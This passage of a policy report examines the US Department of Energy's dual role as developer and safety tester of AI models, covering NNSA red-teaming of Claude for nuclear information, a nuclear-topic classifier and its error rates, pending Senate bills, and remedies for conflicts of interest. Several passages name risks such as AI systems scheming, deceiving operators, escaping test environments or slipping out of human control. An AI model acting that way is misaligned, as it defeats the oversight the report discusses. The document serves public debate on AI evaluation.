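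At the estimated 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the remaining duties would be modest. The public summary of training data might be the most sensitive for the laboratories, since it would have to describe in general terms what they contributed. A model trained with a little more than twice that compute would have to be tested for dangerous behaviour, and neither Arcee nor DOE has announced such tests.

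## The Department of Energy as tester and developer of AI

DOE has announced no hazard test of Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), but its staff have tested companies' models for dangerous knowledge since 2024. A Senate bill would make DOE testing mandatory for the most powerful models. The department would then be judging AI developers while sponsoring and training its own models.

### Nuclear tests and the Claude classifier

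In April 2024 the NNSA began to red-team Anthropic's Claude models to find out whether they would give users information that could help them build a nuclear weapon. The tests started with Claude 3 Sonnet and later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The tests need secrecy because a tester who marks a model's answer about warheads as correct confirms a secret. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have published how the models did.

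After a year of testing, the NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmful and harmless ones. Anthropic described the work in 2025. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate weapons development from talk about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that it could share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and ran it on invented prompts, because the NNSA could not hand over secrets and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations. The NNSA checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier.

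In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the tests used more than 300 prompts. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, these percentages imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. A set of 300 would therefore include only about 80 harmless prompts. A classifier that flags none of 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag almost 4% of harmless prompts in general.

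That uncertainty matters because nearly all real conversations about nuclear topics are harmless. If one in a thousand were harmful and the false-alarm rate were 1%, the classifier would flag about ten harmless conversations for every harmful one. Anthropic did see false alarms in live use when events in the Middle East led many people to discuss nuclear weapons. Summarising several flagged conversations together showed that they were about the news. The 96% figure is a fair result for a small test set, but it is a poor guide to how often a flag is right in practice. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know that it was running.

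A classifier of this kind works on a service that its operator controls. Argonne could add one to its inference service, for example. Like GS1's sandbox, the classifier would give no protection once a model's weights were public.

### Joint testing with the Commerce Department

Other laboratories test models through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set up the taskforce in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members included DOE and ten of its laboratories, the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Pacific Northwest was one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024). The members jointly design tests and run red-teaming exercises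 on nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military risks.

The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI chairs the taskforce, and DOE supplies specialists. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, but they publish little about which models they test or what they find.

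DOE also tests AI products for the energy sector. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* describes STAISYS, a Sandia project that tests AI systems in simulated energy infrastructure. This helps power companies decide whether a tool is safe to install, which is a different question from whether a chatbot could help someone attack the grid.

### Two bills that would have enlarged the role

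The U.S. Senate's Department of Energy AI Act, the lapsed bill to authorise FASST, included a programme to assess the risks of AI. DOE would have had to classify at least seven risks, including AI systems producing classified information, helping with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, writing malware, deceiving an operator and acting against human intentions with little supervision. Five other officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, would have advised DOE. The risk programme would have been part of FASST, which would also have built DOE's models. The risk programme would not have let DOE require companies to submit models.

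Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced a much stronger bill on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give DOE 90 days to set up an evaluation programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and design details. A developer that refused could not release its system, even as open weights, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

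DOE would run classified tests for what the bill calls adverse AI incidents. These include loss of control, use as a weapon by a hostile state, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", meaning attempts to deceive operators about a system's abilities or goals. The red teams would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers. Within 360 days, DOE would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of federal oversight, and it would have to update the plan every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

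The ban on release would end once a developer had taken part and supplied what DOE asked for, even if its system had done badly. The developer would get a report on the risks, and DOE would recommend ways to contain them, but the bill does not require anyone to follow the recommendations.

The bill does not mention models that DOE builds. It covers any "person" that produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in commerce. As in California's law, "person" would probably include a company such as UT-Battelle but not DOE itself. Because the bill covers substantial modification, it might also apply to a laboratory that tuned a frontier company's model, which California's law probably would not. A classified model at Livermore would probably not be covered, because it would not be used in commerce. GS1 would also be exempt, because its estimated compute is about one-twentieth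 of the threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing their leaders for a vote on the bill. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless this Congress passes it.

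Most rival proposals would put the Commerce Department in charge of AI testing. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce who licenses independent organisations to assess companies, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senate negotiators have also discussed letting the secretary send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

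### The case for DOE as an evaluator

Nobody outside the government can replace DOE in testing AI models on nuclear weapons. Its laboratories employ the people who know which details matter, and they have the clearances and secure sites to discuss them. The weapons laboratories can also check a model's answers by calculation. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that machines such as El Capitan can simulate nuclear reactions and weapons effects at a scale unmatched elsewhere. A laboratory could use them to test whether a model's proposed design would work, while a private evaluator could at best judge whether it sounded plausible.

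DOE's practice of analysing hazards before work starts would also be useful in AI testing. At its nuclear facilities, the department itself must approve the contractor's hazard analysis. But engineers understand those physical hazards much better than they understand large models.

Rick Stevens and others add that building models teaches an evaluator what to look for. There is less evidence for this. In the project with Anthropic, the NNSA contributed its knowledge of weapons and Anthropic did the machine learning. The NNSA could write the list of warning signs and check the labels without having trained a language model.

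Training experience would help more with other tests. AuroraGPT's rounding bug, for example, gave Argonne's engineers reason to distrust a falling loss. An evaluator also needs to know how easily fine-tuning can restore an ability a developer has tried to remove, but a laboratory could learn that by fine-tuning open models, without training its own.

DOE's advantage is smaller outside nuclear weapons. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide to Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee, who said that testing whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise. The aide said a third party might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment.

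### Judging its own models

The Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until Congress split the two functions in 1974. Representative Ro Khanna has called for a new AI regulator like those for nuclear energy and airplanes, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. DOE would be an odd choice for that role if it kept building AI models.

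The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a related complaint about the June 2026 executive order on cyber risks. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the threshold for a dangerous model and decide which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. DOE would have a further problem if it tested its own models, because it would also want a favourable result.

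DOE has plenty of reasons to want that. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), updated in May 2026, calls the Genesis Mission "a defining moment in American history". Even the NNSA, which does the nuclear testing, promotes AI for its speed. NNSA (2026) says Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle it developed with AI, went from design to flight testing on a "sharply compressed timeline". Darío Gil is citing the mission's results in asking Congress for more money. If a DOE tester found in December that GS1 could help with a cyberattack, the finding would come just before the promised release of the department's first open model.

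There is no public evidence that DOE has toned down or withheld a test result, and none of its own models is yet powerful enough to give it much reason to do so. The concern is based on incentives. It already applies to GS1 and to tuned copies of companies' models, and would extend to a frontier-scale laboratory model if one were built.

DOE's dependence on companies' models creates a second conflict that would remain even if DOE never trained a large model. If it wrote a harsh report on a supplier, its scientists could lose a tool they use every day. Companies also worry that DOE could use their weights and training data in its own model work, since the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let DOE collect both and contains no rule against that use.

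### Remedies

Several tools could limit the conflict between DOE's roles as tester and developer while keeping its expertise. They differ mainly in whether they apply before a model is released and whether they can block the release.

| Remedy | Who would check a DOE model | When | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Commerce's centre, a licensed firm or a research centre tied to another department | Before release | Only if a law or contract requires a pass |
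| Inspector general | Auditors within DOE who also report to Congress | Usually afterwards | None |
| Reports to Congress | Committees and their staff | Yearly | Indirect, through laws and budgets |
| Published safety case | Anyone with the knowledge to read it | Before release | None, though errors become visible |
| Release threshold | Whoever measures the model | Before release | Yes |

Outside evaluation does the most to address the conflict between the department's two roles, but CAISSI is poorly equipped to provide it. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this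 could politicise the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

CAISSI also has some ties to DOE. NIST joined the Genesis Mission in August 2026 and plans to carry out two of its efforts there through its centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). Those centres are separate from CAISSI, but NIST's head is also CAISSI's acting director. If the TRAINS Taskforce tested GS1, staff from ten DOE laboratories could be among the testers.

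The Federation of American Scientists suggests using research centres funded by the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to test companies' models. The proposal also suits DOE's models. These centres already have secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from AI developers. They would also have no stake in Genesis. The national laboratories are the same kind of legal body but depend on DOE. The NNSA would still have to write and mark the nuclear questions, though another department could decide how the results should affect a model's release.

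Having one DOE laboratory test another's model would be cheaper. Livermore's contractor earns no extra fee if Argonne's model succeeds, but all 17 laboratories are partners in ModCon, the Genesis model consortium, and both contractors ultimately answer to the Secretary. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also calls for blind evaluations, "to the extent feasible", in which testers presumably would not know whose model they had. That would be difficult with a DOE model, because testers could probably recognize it by its skill with beamline logs and old Fortran.

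DOE's inspector general could check whether a laboratory ran the tests it claimed to have run and whether a manager overrode the result. The office can read internal records that no outside evaluator would see. But it can't order DOE to change course, and it would need to hire or borrow people who understand the tests. Its main value would be as a deterrent, because staff tend to write down their reasons for a decision when they know someone may audit it.

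Reports to Congress have a weaker record. Congress started asking in August 2026 why CAISSI had stopped publishing its results, and the centre still had not resumed by November. A yearly report would also come too late for an open model released between reports. Lawmakers may press harder in 2027, since incoming committee leaders have promised many investigations of AI companies and government technology, according to Lau and colleagues.

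A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For GS1, it might claim that the open weights would give no meaningful help to someone trying to make a nerve agent. The evidence would have to include tests after fine-tuning, and the safety case would have to list what the testers had not tried. DOE could withhold the questions about nuclear weapons and still publish who ran the tests, how they ran them, and whether the model passed. Chemists and security researchers could then find mistakes DOE missed or preferred not to look for.

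Federal practice is moving away from that kind of openness. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing companies' models by August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not released the text. Neither the government nor a company has to publish a result or even disclose that a test took place. DOE could publish more about its own models than it asks of companies, because no company's trade secrets would be at stake in a model trained by a laboratory.

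A release threshold is the only remedy in the table that can stop a model by itself, and its effect depends on what it measures. A compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is simple to check but would not stop any model DOE is known to have planned. A threshold based on danger would cover smaller models. Anthropic has pitched a draft bill that would let the government block a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that the state laws call catastrophic, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that only the Commerce Department could ask a judge for an order to block a model, and that the draft expressly bars other departments from suspending one. DOE could presumably still tell its own contractor, as a customer, to hold a model back.

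DOE could write such a threshold into its laboratories' contracts, but the Secretary could waive it. A statute would bind the Secretary too. For GS1, a contract term giving an outside tester the right to delay the release would be enough. DOE's unpublished agreement with Arcee may already include such a term.
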